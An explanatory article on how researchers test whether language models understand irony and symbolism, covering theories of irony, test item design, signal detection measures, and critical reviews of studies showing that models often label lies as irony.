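# Testing whether language models understand irony and symbols in context, and how the prompt changes the result

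## What irony and symbols are, and how a test of them is built

Irony and symbolism are two ways of meaning something other than what words or pictures literally express. People who call a ruined evening "lovely" usually mean that it was awful, and a rose in a poem often stands for love. Readers have to work out these meanings from context and general knowledge. Researchers test whether large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this too. LLMs learn mostly by predicting which words come next in huge amounts of text. To test a model, researchers give it a prompt, which is all the text it receives, and score what it writes back.

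Two singers, Amy and Cathy, perform in the same opera. They often sing off key, and some people in the audience start to whisper and chuckle. After the show Amy tells Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." Amy is being ironic. The same remark would be sincere if the singing had been excellent and the applause long. It would be a lie if they had sung badly and Amy said it to avoid blame from a strict director who might dismiss performers for mistakes.

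Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, gave all three versions, as part of a larger set, to people and to language models. The opera story comes from older research on human readers. Spotorno, Cheylus and colleagues (2013), in *What's behind a P600?*, recorded the brain activity of French students as they read stories like this one. The ironic and literal versions of each story differed by at most two lines, and the target sentence was the same in both. A reader who calls that sentence ironic in one version and sincere in the other must therefore be using the context. Two versions like these form a context pair.

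### Irony

Irony means saying one thing while wanting the hearer to notice that you hold a different, often opposite, attitude. That intention separates irony from lying. Amy says something false in both stories with bad singing. She expects the falsehood to be obvious to Cathy, but her job may depend on hiding it from the director.

Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, usually to mock or criticise. Amy's remark to Cathy is arguably too rueful to count, since Amy sang badly as well, but a spectator who said the same kind of thing to the singers' faces would be sarcastic. The line between irony and sarcasm is fuzzy, and many datasets ignore it. Guo, Sun and Guan ask their models for one probability for "irony or sarcasm". Veale's *Me, Myself and Irony* (2025) treats sarcasm as irony whose play-acting has lost its subtlety. Situational irony is different. Giora and Attardo, in *Irony*, give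 the example of a rescuer who saves someone from drowning and then discovers that the person is their worst enemy. Nobody in that story says anything ironic, so there is no speaker's attitude to recover.

Researchers mostly draw on three accounts of how irony works. The oldest is the philosopher Paul Grice's. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, and therefore to follow certain maxims, one of which is "Do not say what you believe to be false." A liar breaks this maxim secretly, but an ironic speaker flouts it, breaking it so openly that hearers can't think the speaker is trying to mislead them. In Grice's example, someone whose close friend X has just betrayed a secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the whole story. The hearers can tell that the speaker doesn't believe this and knows they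 can tell. Assuming the remark has some point, they can infer that the speaker means some other, obviously related claim. The most obvious one is the contradictory, that X is not a fine friend.

This seems about right as a description of the inference, but it doesn't explain why anyone would talk this way. *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers* (Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example. Diana has recommended a restaurant to Nausicaa and Richard. The main course is very disappointing, and Nausicaa tells Richard, "The food is really succulent!" She is conveying an attitude, since Richard already knows the food is bad and she could have said so directly. Grice came to think so too, and wrote a few years later that irony has to reflect a hostile or derogatory judgment or feeling.

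Echoic theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed, explains irony through the speaker's attitude. The ironic speaker echoes a thought in order to reject it, whether the thought is someone else's or one the speaker used to hold. Nausicaa is echoing Diana's praise of the restaurant. The theory also covers irony that has no meaning to reverse. Nausicaa could ask Richard, "Did you remember to get their business card?", and a question has no opposite. *Irony and relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1998) discusses a mother who looks at her child's messy room and says that she loves children who keep their rooms clean. She means what she says, but she rejects the idea that it would be a fitting thing to say here.

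The theory also explains why people blame by seeming to praise far more often than they praise by seeming to blame. Everybody always wants things to go well, so a speaker can always echo that hope. But saying ironically that a tennis player "was certainly knocked out early", after the player has reached the semi-final, works only if somebody had expected or wanted an early exit. The theory relies on a very broad notion of echo, which includes imagined thoughts, social norms and universal desires, and a sceptic may suspect that a determined analyst could find an echo anywhere. Sperber and Wilson reply that most utterances have no suitable thought available to echo, and that hearers accept an echoic reading only when it helps to make the remark relevant.

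Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig set out the pretense account in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). On this account, an ironic speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgment talking to an audience that doesn't know better, and the real listener is supposed to see through the act. Amy pretends to be a singer foolish enough to think that the evening went well, and Cathy, who was there, recognizes the pretense. In *Verbal Irony* (1984), Sperber answered that this might describe parody but fails to account for many types of irony. The matter was still open more than twenty years later, when Wilson observed in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (2006) that some theorists can't tell the two accounts apart and that others have combined them.

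A test builder doesn't have to choose between these accounts, because each suggests something to vary in a story. Based on Grice's account, the builder can make the falsehood open or hidden, as in the switch from Cathy to the director. Based on echoic theory, the builder can add an earlier remark, for instance by having Cathy predict before the show that the performance will be superb. If pretense matters, so does what the listener knows, and Amy can make the same remark to Bob, who missed the show and waited in a nearby bar.

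In a 1984 study described by Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, Jorgensen and colleagues found that human readers more often took an out-of-place remark as ironic when it echoed something planted earlier in the story. Shared knowledge is a less reliable cue. It usually separates irony from deception, but Mazzarella and Pouscoulous point out that Nausicaa could say "The food was really succulent!" ironically to Diana, who still thinks the food is very good, by relying on tone of voice and facial expression. A written story has neither unless the writer describes them, so the Bob version is difficult to mark right or wrong.

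### Symbols

A symbol is a signifier that stands for a signified. The terms come from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. *AI-Generated Imagery* (2023) explains that, for him, the signifier is the physical form a sign takes and the signified is the concept it represents, so the terms apply to every word. *Decoding Symbolism in Language Models* (Guo, Hwa and Kovashka, 2023) uses them in a narrower sense from media studies, where the signifier is an object or content that a person observes, such as a rose, and the signified is the idea it symbolises, such as love.

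A conventional symbol has a symbolic meaning that is widely shared, at least within a culture. Roses stand for love and lions for pride in almost any English poem. A situated symbol gets its symbolic meaning from its particular context. Guo, Hwa and Kovashka give the example of a baby, which often represents innocence but symbolises burden and responsibility in the arms of a harried parent. The letter "A" that Hester Prynne wears in *The Scarlet Letter* is an extreme case, because the novel develops its meaning over multiple chapters. Researchers still find the distinction useful for current models, and Hwa (2026) builds a talk around it in *Symbolism and Meaning in Large Language Models*.

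Metaphors and idioms also put one thing in place of another. A metaphor picks out a property that two things share, so "John is a shark" means that John is ruthless. An idiom, such as "kick the bucket", has a fixed meaning that can't be worked out from its separate words. A symbol doesn't have to share any obvious property with what it stands for, and it can stand for more than one thing. These devices can also combine with irony. Grice imagines someone saying "You are the cream in my coffee", which the hearer has to read first as a metaphor (you are my pride and joy) and then reverse (you are my bane).

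Some ironic phrases are conventional, much as some symbols are. Sperber and Wilson discuss "Fat chance there is of Arsenal winning the Cup", a phrase so fixed that it is hard to imagine anyone meaning it literally. A model trained on thousands of uses of "fat chance" can interpret it correctly without using the context, just as it can link roses with love. Such items show that the model has learned a common association. Testing whether it uses context requires items more like the baby or the opera examples.

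### The parts of a test item

Every item has a context, a target and a question. In the opera story, the context is everything before Amy's remark, and the target is the remark. For a symbol, the target is the sign, and the context might be a short description of the scene around it. The question can take many forms. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys tests of pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning, and lists multiple-choice questions, free answers and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Guo, Hwa and Kovashka instead had some of their models fill a gap in a sentence saying that the signifier "is a symbol of" something.

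Test results can depend heavily on what the model is asked. Veale had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write a thousand neutral comparisons and a thousand ironic ones, such as "Conor McGregor is the Mother Teresa of sportsmanship". When asked to rate how ironic each comparison was, the same model scored a random one from the ironic set above a random one from the neutral set only about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Veale instead combined two other ratings by the model, high positivity and low believability, the figure rose to 81%. Neither figure could be expected to reach 100%, because some of the comparisons meant to be ironic weren't. Still, the combined ratings held information about irony that the direct ratings mostly lacked.

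The answer key records which reading counts as correct. Researchers who write their own stories can decide this as they write. Those who collect real text need someone to label it, and Ma and colleagues describe projects that use crowdworkers and others that use experts. Either way, a key with two values marks each item as ironic or not, though irony may have no sharp boundary. If irony is an attitude, as in echoic theory, it comes in degrees, and Sperber and Wilson expect borderline cases. For example, Alice tells Humpty Dumpty that he seems very clever at explaining words, and they read her remark as a mixture of awe, bafflement and a touch of irony. A model that disagrees with the key on an item like that hasn't necessarily misread it.

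The test also needs non-ironic items, and these should not be too easy. *A New Test for Irony Detection*, which describes a test for people, crosses irony with praise and criticism, so it includes literal praise and literal criticism as well as their ironic counterparts. If every non-ironic story were a happy one, a judge could score perfectly by calling any nice remark about a bad event ironic, without considering what the speaker wanted. A cue like this, which gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure, is a shortcut. This shortcut fails on the story with the director, because the remark is nice and the event is bad, but Amy is lying.

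To give the item to a language model, the tester adds an instruction. Guo, Sun and Guan put theirs before the story. It defines five quantities, including the probability that the remark is ironic and the probability that the speaker sincerely believes the situation is positive. The model must rate each with a number between 0 and 1, use an intermediate value when uncertain, and give no explanation.

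The tester then needs a rule for turning the output into a score. If the model returns 0.73 for irony, that counts as "ironic" with a cut-off of 0.5 but "not ironic" with a cut-off of 0.8. The tester compares this label with the answer key. Free-text answers are harder to score because a person or another program has to decide what the answer was. A model that ignores the required format can lose points even if it understood the irony.

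This prompt contains no solved examples, which makes it a zero-shot test. In a few-shot test, the prompt includes a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the item to be judged. A demonstration might describe two friends who fish all day and catch nothing, have one of them say "This has been a productive day", and then give the answer, "ironic". The demonstrations add text for the model to take into account but don't retrain it.

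In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester asks the model to write out its reasoning steps before it answers. For the opera story, the steps might cover what Amy believes about the evening, what Cathy already knows, and what Amy wants Cathy to conclude. The tester can do this with or without demonstrations, and some recent models have a reasoning mode that does much the same. Guo, Sun and Guan found that DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from 2025, wrongly called 45 of 60 non-ironic stories ironic with reasoning and 44 without it. This comparison covers one model and variants of ten plots, and they sensibly do not generalise from it.

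### Separating ability from bias

Accuracy, the share of items that a judge gets right, mixes up two things. One is how well the judge tells ironic items from non-ironic ones. The other is how readily the judge says "ironic" when in doubt. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception and decisions, pulls them apart with the help of two rates:

HR = hits / (hits + misses)

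FAR = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

The hit rate (HR) is the share of ironic items that the judge calls ironic. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of non-ironic items that the judge calls ironic. In a hypothetical test, two judges each read 100 ironic and 100 non-ironic stories.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80% | 1.8 | −0.38 |
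| Judge B | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80% | 1.8 | +0.38 |

Both get 160 of the 200 stories right, but they make different mistakes. Judge A sees irony in sincere remarks, while Judge B misses irony that is there. The last two columns come from these formulas:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −[z(HR) + z(FAR)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. For Judge A, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.3) = −0.52. The difference between them is d′, 1.8, and minus half their sum is c, −0.38.

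Using z makes sense under a simple model of how a judge decides. Each story gives the judge an impression of how ironic it is. Impressions of non-ironic stories form one bell curve, and those of ironic stories form a second curve of the same width, further to the right. The judge sets a cut-off and answers "ironic" for every story whose impression falls above it. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

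The formulas for d′ and c can be derived by setting the midpoint between the peaks to 0, so that the peaks sit at −d′/2 and +d′/2 and the cut-off at c. The share of ironic stories above the cut-off then gives z(HR) = d′/2 − c, and the share of non-ironic ones gives z(FAR) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(HR) − z(FAR) = d′, and adding them gives z(HR) + z(FAR) = −2c. A negative c means the cut-off is too far to the left, so the judge answers "ironic" too readily.

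Accuracy, unlike d′ and c, also depends on the mix of ironic and non-ironic items. If the same two judges read 80 ironic stories and 20 non-ironic ones, and their habits stay the same, Judge A now gets 86% right and Judge B only 74%, though neither has become better or worse at telling irony from sincerity. A judge who said "ironic" every time would get 80%.

The 300 human participants whose answers Guo, Sun and Guan analysed were also biased towards answering "ironic", at least when judged against the answer key. They had a hit rate of 0.87 and a false-alarm rate of 0.38, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.4.

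These measures need care when a judge is nearly perfect. The value of z rises steeply when a rate is close to 0 or 1, and z(1) is infinite, so researchers have to adjust a perfect hit rate slightly before they can use it. Each model in that experiment judged 80 ironic stories. z(HR) is 1.96 with 78 hits and 2.24 with 79, so one story can change d′ by more than a quarter of a point.

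## Testing irony with short stories that change one detail at a time

Putting the same sentence in both versions of a story, as in the opera example, prevents a model from using vocabulary to tell ironic remarks from sincere ones. If the ironic and sincere remarks came from different sets of stories, the ironic ones would probably contain more exaggeration, and a model could identify many of them without using the stories at all. Spotorno and colleagues chose ironic sentences for their brain recordings partly because such sentences "can serve as their own controls".

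The method also works for implied meanings other than irony. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests models on everyday questions such as "Have you done your homework?" When a stern father asks a daughter who is gaming, he means that she should stop gaming and do her homework. When a panicked student asks her classmates, she means that she hasn't done hers. The model chooses among five interpretations, and each wrong one would be reasonable in some other context, so it can't find the answer just by eliminating implausible options.

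The story can also allow shortcuts, such as reversing any cheerful remark about a misfortune. Psychologists who study children guard against this shortcut with stories about lies. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony* describes one in which Simon has not cleaned his room and doesn't know that his grandmother has seen the mess. He says, "I did a really good job cleaning up my room." A child who reverses this remark will think Simon is admitting that the room is dirty, when he hopes his grandmother will believe him.

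### Multiple-choice stories

Early tests of language models did not take all of these precautions. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used short stories that researchers had written for experiments on people. They covered seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and polite lies. In one irony item, Stefan and Kim are fighting in the back seat of the car on a holiday, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The model has to pick what he wanted to convey from four options:

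- He doesn't want to listen to his kids' arguments (correct).
- He enjoys listening to his kids fighting (literal).
- The air conditioning is keeping them cool (a distractor that picks up on "pleasant").
- He has remembered his wife's birthday (a distractor unrelated to the story).

The advantage of this design is that the type of wrong answer helps show what went wrong. A model that picks the birthday is probably guessing, while one that picks the literal option has at least understood the sentence.

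Hu and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to "1", "2", "3" and "4" as the next piece of text, rather than having the models write answers. They counted the most probable number as the model's answer. They repeated each item with the options in five different orders, because a model may give one number a higher probability whichever option it labels. They compared the models' answers with those of 374 people.

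The seven models date from 2019 to 2022, and the smallest did no better than chance. The largest, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored well above chance on most tasks and came close to people on some. Their three weakest areas were irony, humour and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims. Hu and colleagues suggest that in all three, a speaker violates the listener's expectations.

When text-davinci-002 answered incorrectly, it mostly chose the literal option and rarely a distractor. People made fewer mistakes, but theirs followed the same pattern. The larger models also tended to put less probability on the right answer for the irony items that people found hard.

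The researchers then deleted the stories and kept only the remark and the question. This hurt performance on irony more than on any other phenomenon they tested, for both the three best models and a new group of 30 people. That makes sense, because "it is so pleasant here" is an ordinary compliment without the fighting children, while a metaphor such as "the investors are squirrels collecting nuts" can be understood on its own. So even models from 2022 were using the story to some extent.

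When Hu and colleagues shuffled the words of the stories, the best models still scored reasonably well on most tasks, including irony. The models may have needed little more than the presence of a word like "fighting". The researchers didn't test people on the shuffled stories, so we don't know how much of the irony a human reader would have recovered.

Later models do much better on the same irony items. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It got 69% right when it had to reply with the answer alone and 86% when it first reasoned step by step. When instructed to reason in line with a short summary of Grice's theory, it reached 92%, about the human level. Changing the prompt moved the score by up to 23 points on the same stories, so none of these figures should be treated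 as GPT-4o's definitive score.

Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may not be errors. In one item that GPT-4o got wrong with every main prompt, a teacher tells the principal that a new student who did poorly on her entrance exam "is really sharp". The answer key lists the remark as ironic. Sato and colleagues think the item is hard even for humans and might need more context to settle.

A bigger problem with this set of irony items is that every remark in it is ironic. The literal option is always wrong, so a model that treated every remark as ironic would get full marks. Because the only likely mistake is to read a remark too literally, the finding that models err in that direction is partly a product of the test.

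### Sarcastic remarks and their sincere twins

Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy (2025) used context pairs in *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*. They wrote 56 stories that end in a short remark, each in a sarcastic and a neutral version. For many stories, changing one word was enough, such as "slowly" to "quickly". They wrote 448 questions, some closed, with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no, and some open, beginning with words like "what". Some questions were about the remark and others only about the events, to check whether a model that missed the sarcasm had still followed the story.

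| | Questions about the events | Questions about sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 89.28% | 84.82% |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | 95.55% | 93.30% |
| People | 94.20% | 91.51% |

The paper's title overstates the result a little, because only o3 reaches the human level. GPT-4 falls about seven points short on sarcasm. o3 scores only slightly higher than people. The percentages are consistent with a test of 224 sarcasm questions, of which o3 got 209 right and people the equivalent of 205.

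The human baseline is also weak, because there were few participants and none were native speakers. Tamás and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't know the rules or slang of the sports in the stories. On the work-related stories, people scored only 71.43%. The researchers decline to say that o3 outperformed humans, but the result does support the claim that a 2025 model could tell sarcastic remarks from sincere ones about as well as some fluent readers.

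Accuracy per question can overstate how well a model understands irony if the model gives the same answer to both versions of a story. A model that called every remark sincere would still get half of the sarcasm questions right, but its pair accuracy, the share of context pairs in which both readings are correct, would be zero. If the 224 questions form 112 pairs, o3's 15 mistakes put its pair accuracy between 87% (every mistake is in a different pair) and 93% (the mistakes mostly fall two to a pair), so o3 can't have given the same answer to every question. GPT-4's 34 mistakes put its pair accuracy between 70% and 85%.

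Models and people both did worse on closed questions than on open ones. GPT-4 scored 84.82% on closed questions and 89.28% on open ones. This is a bit surprising, since a guess is far more likely to be right on a yes/no question than on an open one. Tamás and colleagues think a fixed choice of answers pushes readers, and GPT-4 especially, towards the literal meaning.

Results also depend on the type of irony. *Understanding ironic utterances* (Wen and Tian, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with people, and both had perfect scores on situational irony, visual irony and irony that combines media. Verbal irony, the kind in the opera story, caused significant difficulties, and Wen and Tian describe it as the main obstacle for language models. The other items were too easy to separate the model from people, so a single overall score for irony would have hidden the more informative results on verbal irony.

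### Ten stories in fourteen versions

None of these designs includes a story in which a speaker says something nice about a bad event without meaning it or being ironic. Guo and colleagues, whose materials include the opera story, wrote several such stories. They wrote fourteen versions of each of ten plots, 140 stories in total.

The story has five versions, which differ in how well the evening goes. At grade 0, the singing is excellent and the applause is long. At grade 1, the show goes smoothly and the applause is polite. At grade 2, Amy sings well but Cathy goes off key in a solo. Grade 3 is the familiar version, in which both sing off key and the audience chuckles. At grade 4, Amy's voice cracks, Cathy trips over a prop, and people boo and walk out. Amy says the same thing in all five versions. The researchers had 60 other people rate the outcomes, and the ratings fell steadily from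 grade to grade, as intended.

Three versions keep the events of grade 3 and change only the wording or formatting. One puts quotation marks around "superb", another starts a new line before the remark, and the third adds "however" before the bad news.

The last six versions change what the characters know, say or want. In one, Cathy predicts a superb performance before the show. In another, the story states that both singers know how badly it went. In two versions Amy talks to Bob, who wasn't there, and one of these adds that he knows nothing about how it went. In the other two Amy reports to the strict director, and one of these adds that she doesn't want to be blamed.

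The 300 participants were native speakers of Chinese, and each read 14 of the stories in Chinese translation. The researchers tested ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Grok 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts twice because it took the test with and without reasoning. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't describe the best models of December 2026. People and models gave each story five ratings, which the researchers turned into right and wrong answers.

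| What the reader rates | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker believe things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models beat people on everything except irony itself. This is odd, because the other four ratings look like the ingredients of an irony judgment. They ask about theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. (The belief scores are less impressive than they look. The key counts the speaker as sincerely positive in only 20 of the 140 stories, so always answering "no" would give 86%.)

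Every model was better than people at telling ironic stories from the rest, as measured by sensitivity (d′). People scored 1.42, while the models ranged from 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning to 2.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models were also far more biased towards answering "ironic". Their bias scores (c) ranged from −1.34 to −1.64, compared with −0.41 for people.

For people, these figures correspond to 87% hits and 38% false alarms. Running the formulas for d′ and c backwards gives the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

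Gemini 2.5 Pro: z(HR) = 2.07/2 + 1.46 ≈ 2.50, so HR ≈ 99%

Gemini 2.5 Pro: z(FAR) = −2.07/2 + 1.46 ≈ 0.43, so FAR ≈ 67%

Gemini almost never misses irony, but it also detects irony in two out of three stories that have none. Its accuracy is about 71%. The bell-curve model predicts that with the same sensitivity and no bias, Gemini would have 85% hits and 15% false alarms, for an accuracy of 85%.

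The ranking of the models by d′ means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each labeled 40 of the 60 non-ironic stories ironic, and their d′ values (2.07 and 1.81) differ only because Grok missed one ironic story. Some of the d′ values for the other ratings also look like calculation errors. On the listener's reaction, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified about half of the positive cases with no false alarms, yet its published d′ is −0.05, which would mean it did no better than chance.

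Across the five grades, people's average irony rating climbs gradually, from 0.09 at grade 0 to 0.85 at grade 4. The models' average is already 0.38 at grade 1, where nothing has gone wrong and "superb" is at most a slight exaggeration. From grade 2 onwards, it stays between 0.93 and 0.95. At grade 2, Amy has sung well, Cathy hasn't, and Amy tells her that "we" were superb. Amy could be mocking Cathy or consoling her, and a rating above 0.9 leaves little room for the second reading.

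The smooth human curve may partly result from averaging. If some people switch to "ironic" at grade 2 and others only at grade 4, their average will rise gradually even though no single person's ratings do. Guo and colleagues report that the medians show a similar contrast between people and models, so averaging is less likely to explain the whole difference.

Models read too much into remarks in English as well. Arai and Ren describe an older sibling who confidently asks a younger one, struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On the hardest 400 items in their test, o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62% (all models from 2025), against 88% for people. These scores probably overstate the gap, because Arai and Ren picked the items partly for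 disagreement between models and annotators, and only from items on which at least four of five people had already agreed.

Surface cues also affected the ratings of the opera stories and their companions. Quotation marks around the key word multiplied the odds of an ironic reading by about 3.6, "however" by 2.2 and a line break by 2.0. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on superficial features. But the quotation marks had a *smaller* effect on models than on people, and the effects of the other two cues didn't differ significantly between the groups. Quotation marks are also hardly a superficial cue. *Don't Get Me Wrong*, an experiment with German readers, treats them as a conventional way to mark irony. The line break is a better example of a superficial cue because it doesn't mean anything, but it affected people's ratings too.

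### Lies that models call ironic

The most important result concerns the director. When the story says that Amy doesn't want to be blamed, she is plainly lying, and the models' average rating for whether she wants the listener to think well of the evening rises from 0.14 to 0.91. People's average rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so if anything, the models respond to the deception more strongly.

A reader who understands irony should then rate the remark as less ironic, because Amy no longer wants anyone to realize that she doesn't mean what she says. People lower their ratings, but the models barely do. Guo and colleagues call this "intent-irony decoupling", meaning that the models identify the speaker's intention but don't use it when they judge whether the remark is ironic.

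The explicit lie divided the odds of irony by about 9 for people, which would lower a rating of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) to about 0.3. For the models, it divided the odds by only about 2.3. Since the models start at around 0.94, their rating falls to roughly 0.87, which still strongly favors irony.

The other changes to what the characters know or say produced similar results. People's irony ratings shifted in the expected direction when Amy talked to Bob instead of Cathy, and when Cathy had predicted a superb performance. The models' ratings hardly changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models show no sign of the processes that echoic theory and the pretense account describe. That conclusion doesn't follow from the stories with Cathy's prediction. An echo should make a remark more ironic, but the models' ratings started at 0.94 and could hardly rise. The stories with Bob are better evidence,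 because the ratings should have fallen in those.

The counts indicate roughly where the false alarms came from. The key marks 60 stories as not ironic, six versions of each plot. Two of the six are grades 0 and 1. The other four are almost certainly the two conversations with Bob and the two with the director, which make up 40 stories. Every model called at least 40 of the 60 ironic, and the highest count was 47. By far the simplest explanation is that nearly every model called all 40 conversation stories ironic, plus a few from grade 1. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the remaining 100 stories.

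Most of the errors seem to come from one type of story, in which somebody says something false and means to be believed. This changes how to interpret the bias figure, c. A strongly negative c suggests a judge who says "ironic" too readily for every type of story, and the ratings at grade 1 show some of that. But moving the cut-off might not fix errors that come mostly from one type. The models could be applying a different idea of irony, in which any insincere remark about a bad event counts.

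### Do the models only simulate comprehension?

Guo and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that current models simulate the output of irony comprehension without the mental processes behind it, and that they rely on a clash between what the speaker says and what has happened. The second claim fits the data well. The models rate a cheerful remark after a bad event as highly ironic regardless of who is listening or what the speaker wants. They used the shortcut that the stories about lies were meant to detect.

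The first part is much harder to establish, partly because all the models saw the same prompt, which may have encouraged the error. The prompt defines the irony rating as the probability that the remark "constitutes irony or sarcasm", without excluding lies. It also requires the irony rating to be "consistent with" the ratings for belief and intention if the story shows a gap between the literal statement and the speaker's true attitude. A lie involves the same kind of gap, so a model could easily interpret this as a hint to rate lies as ironic, although it could also interpret it the other way. Results from one prompt can't show whether the wording caused the error. An easy test would be to add a sentence explaining that ironic speakers want listeners to realize they don't mean what they say.

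The order of the ratings matters as well. The prompt lists irony first, so a model that follows the list without reasoning beforehand rates irony before it has written anything about intention. People had all five questions on one page and could think about them in any order. The order can't fully explain the false alarms, since reasoning first did not reduce DeepSeek's. But it does mean that "fails to integrate" may be the wrong description of what the other models were doing.

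The human and model scores also measure different things. People rated how ironic a remark was on a seven-point scale, while models gave the probability that it was ironic. Somebody who is certain that a remark is mildly ironic should give it a middling rating but a very high probability. This difference alone could explain some of the contrast between the gradual human curve and the models' early plateau.

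The answer key is also open to dispute. The explicit lie seems clear enough, at least if irony is defined as something the speaker wants noticed. The other director story mentions a strict boss but gives no motive, so an ironic reading is slightly more plausible. The key is more doubtful for the Bob stories, because Amy's face or tone of voice could still signal irony. Ordinary readers disagreed with the key quite often, with a false-alarm rate of 38%. Some may have answered that a story was ironic because they found the *situation* ironic, with a singer praising a performance that people had laughed at.

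The materials are also narrow. The fourteen versions use the same ten plots, so a quirk in one plot affects every condition. Guo and colleagues describe the stories as English originals that they translated into Chinese and back to check the wording, but Spotorno and colleagues had already written a version of the opera story in French, about singers called Cynthia and Léa. Conventions for irony differ between languages, and a dry remark in one may sound polite or dishonest in another. People and models received the same translations, so this can't easily explain the difference between them, but it limits how far the result generalises. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their findings apply to the models they tested and not to later ones.

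Even if the ratings were completely reliable, they might not show that the models lack something people always use. Katsos and Kissine (2025), in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models*, argue that "irony" names a relation between what a sentence literally means and what the speaker means by it, not a single mental process. They review evidence that people sometimes work out the intended meaning by reasoning about the speaker's mind and sometimes don't, depending on the situation and on the person's age and neurotype. A reader who reaches the right meaning with less effort has still understood the sentence. Hu and colleagues (2022) were similarly cautious, and left open whether their models had no theory of mind or a rough version learned from text.

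That doesn't excuse the models' errors on the lie stories, where the shortcut seems to produce the wrong answer. But it does mean that a set of ratings isn't enough to show that "they only simulate comprehension". A more modest conclusion is that, with this prompt, models from 2024 and 2025 didn't distinguish irony from deception when they applied the word "ironic", even though their other ratings contained most of the information they needed to do so.

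This is compatible with o3 matching people in the experiment by Tamás and colleagues. Their stories contrast a sincere remark with a sarcastic one, much like grades 0 and 3 of the opera story, and the models that Guo and colleagues tested seem to handle that contrast very well. Tamás and colleagues describe no stories in which the speaker lies, so a model that treats every clash as sarcasm would not lose points. The two teams also tested different models, and o3 was not given the example with the director.

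The questions also differ. Tamás and colleagues asked, among other things, what the speaker really meant. Most models in the larger experiment would probably answer correctly if asked what Amy wants the director to think, since they gave a probability of 0.91 that she wants to make a good impression. They go wrong when asked whether that makes her ironic.

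## Testing sarcasm on text people really wrote

Unlike the opera story and others like it, tweets and forum posts don't come with an answer key. Researchers who test models on real text mostly label it using hashtags, the publication that printed it, the judgment of outside readers, or the word of the people who wrote it. All four methods produce some wrong labels, so a model can gain points by matching a wrong label or lose points by answering correctly.

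### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to build a sarcasm test from real text is to use hashtags. A researcher collects tweets tagged #sarcasm or #irony, deletes the tags, and uses untagged tweets as the sincere half of the test. Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data* that many datasets rely on such tags without human annotators. But many people don't tag their sarcastic tweets, so some sarcasm ends up in the sincere half. Writers also have the most reason to add a tag when readers might otherwise miss the sarcasm, so the remaining words may show no sign of sarcasm once the researcher deletes the tag.

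Outside annotators usually know nothing about the writer, so their labels record *perceived* sarcasm, or what sounds sarcastic to a stranger. Only the writer can report *intended* sarcasm. Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy built *iSarcasm* (2019) from tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, who also explained and rephrased each sarcastic one. When outside annotators judged the same tweets, their labels had an F-score of only 0.616 against the writers' labels.

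The F-score combines two rates:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the items called sarcastic that are sarcastic according to the key, and recall is another name for the hit rate. Like accuracy, the F-score depends on the mix of items. A judge who calls everything sarcastic gets an F-score of 0.67 if half of the items are sarcastic, but 0.33 if only a fifth are. Some researchers therefore report a macro F-score, which averages the F-scores for the sarcastic and sincere classes. The same judge gets a macro F-score of 0.33 on a balanced test.

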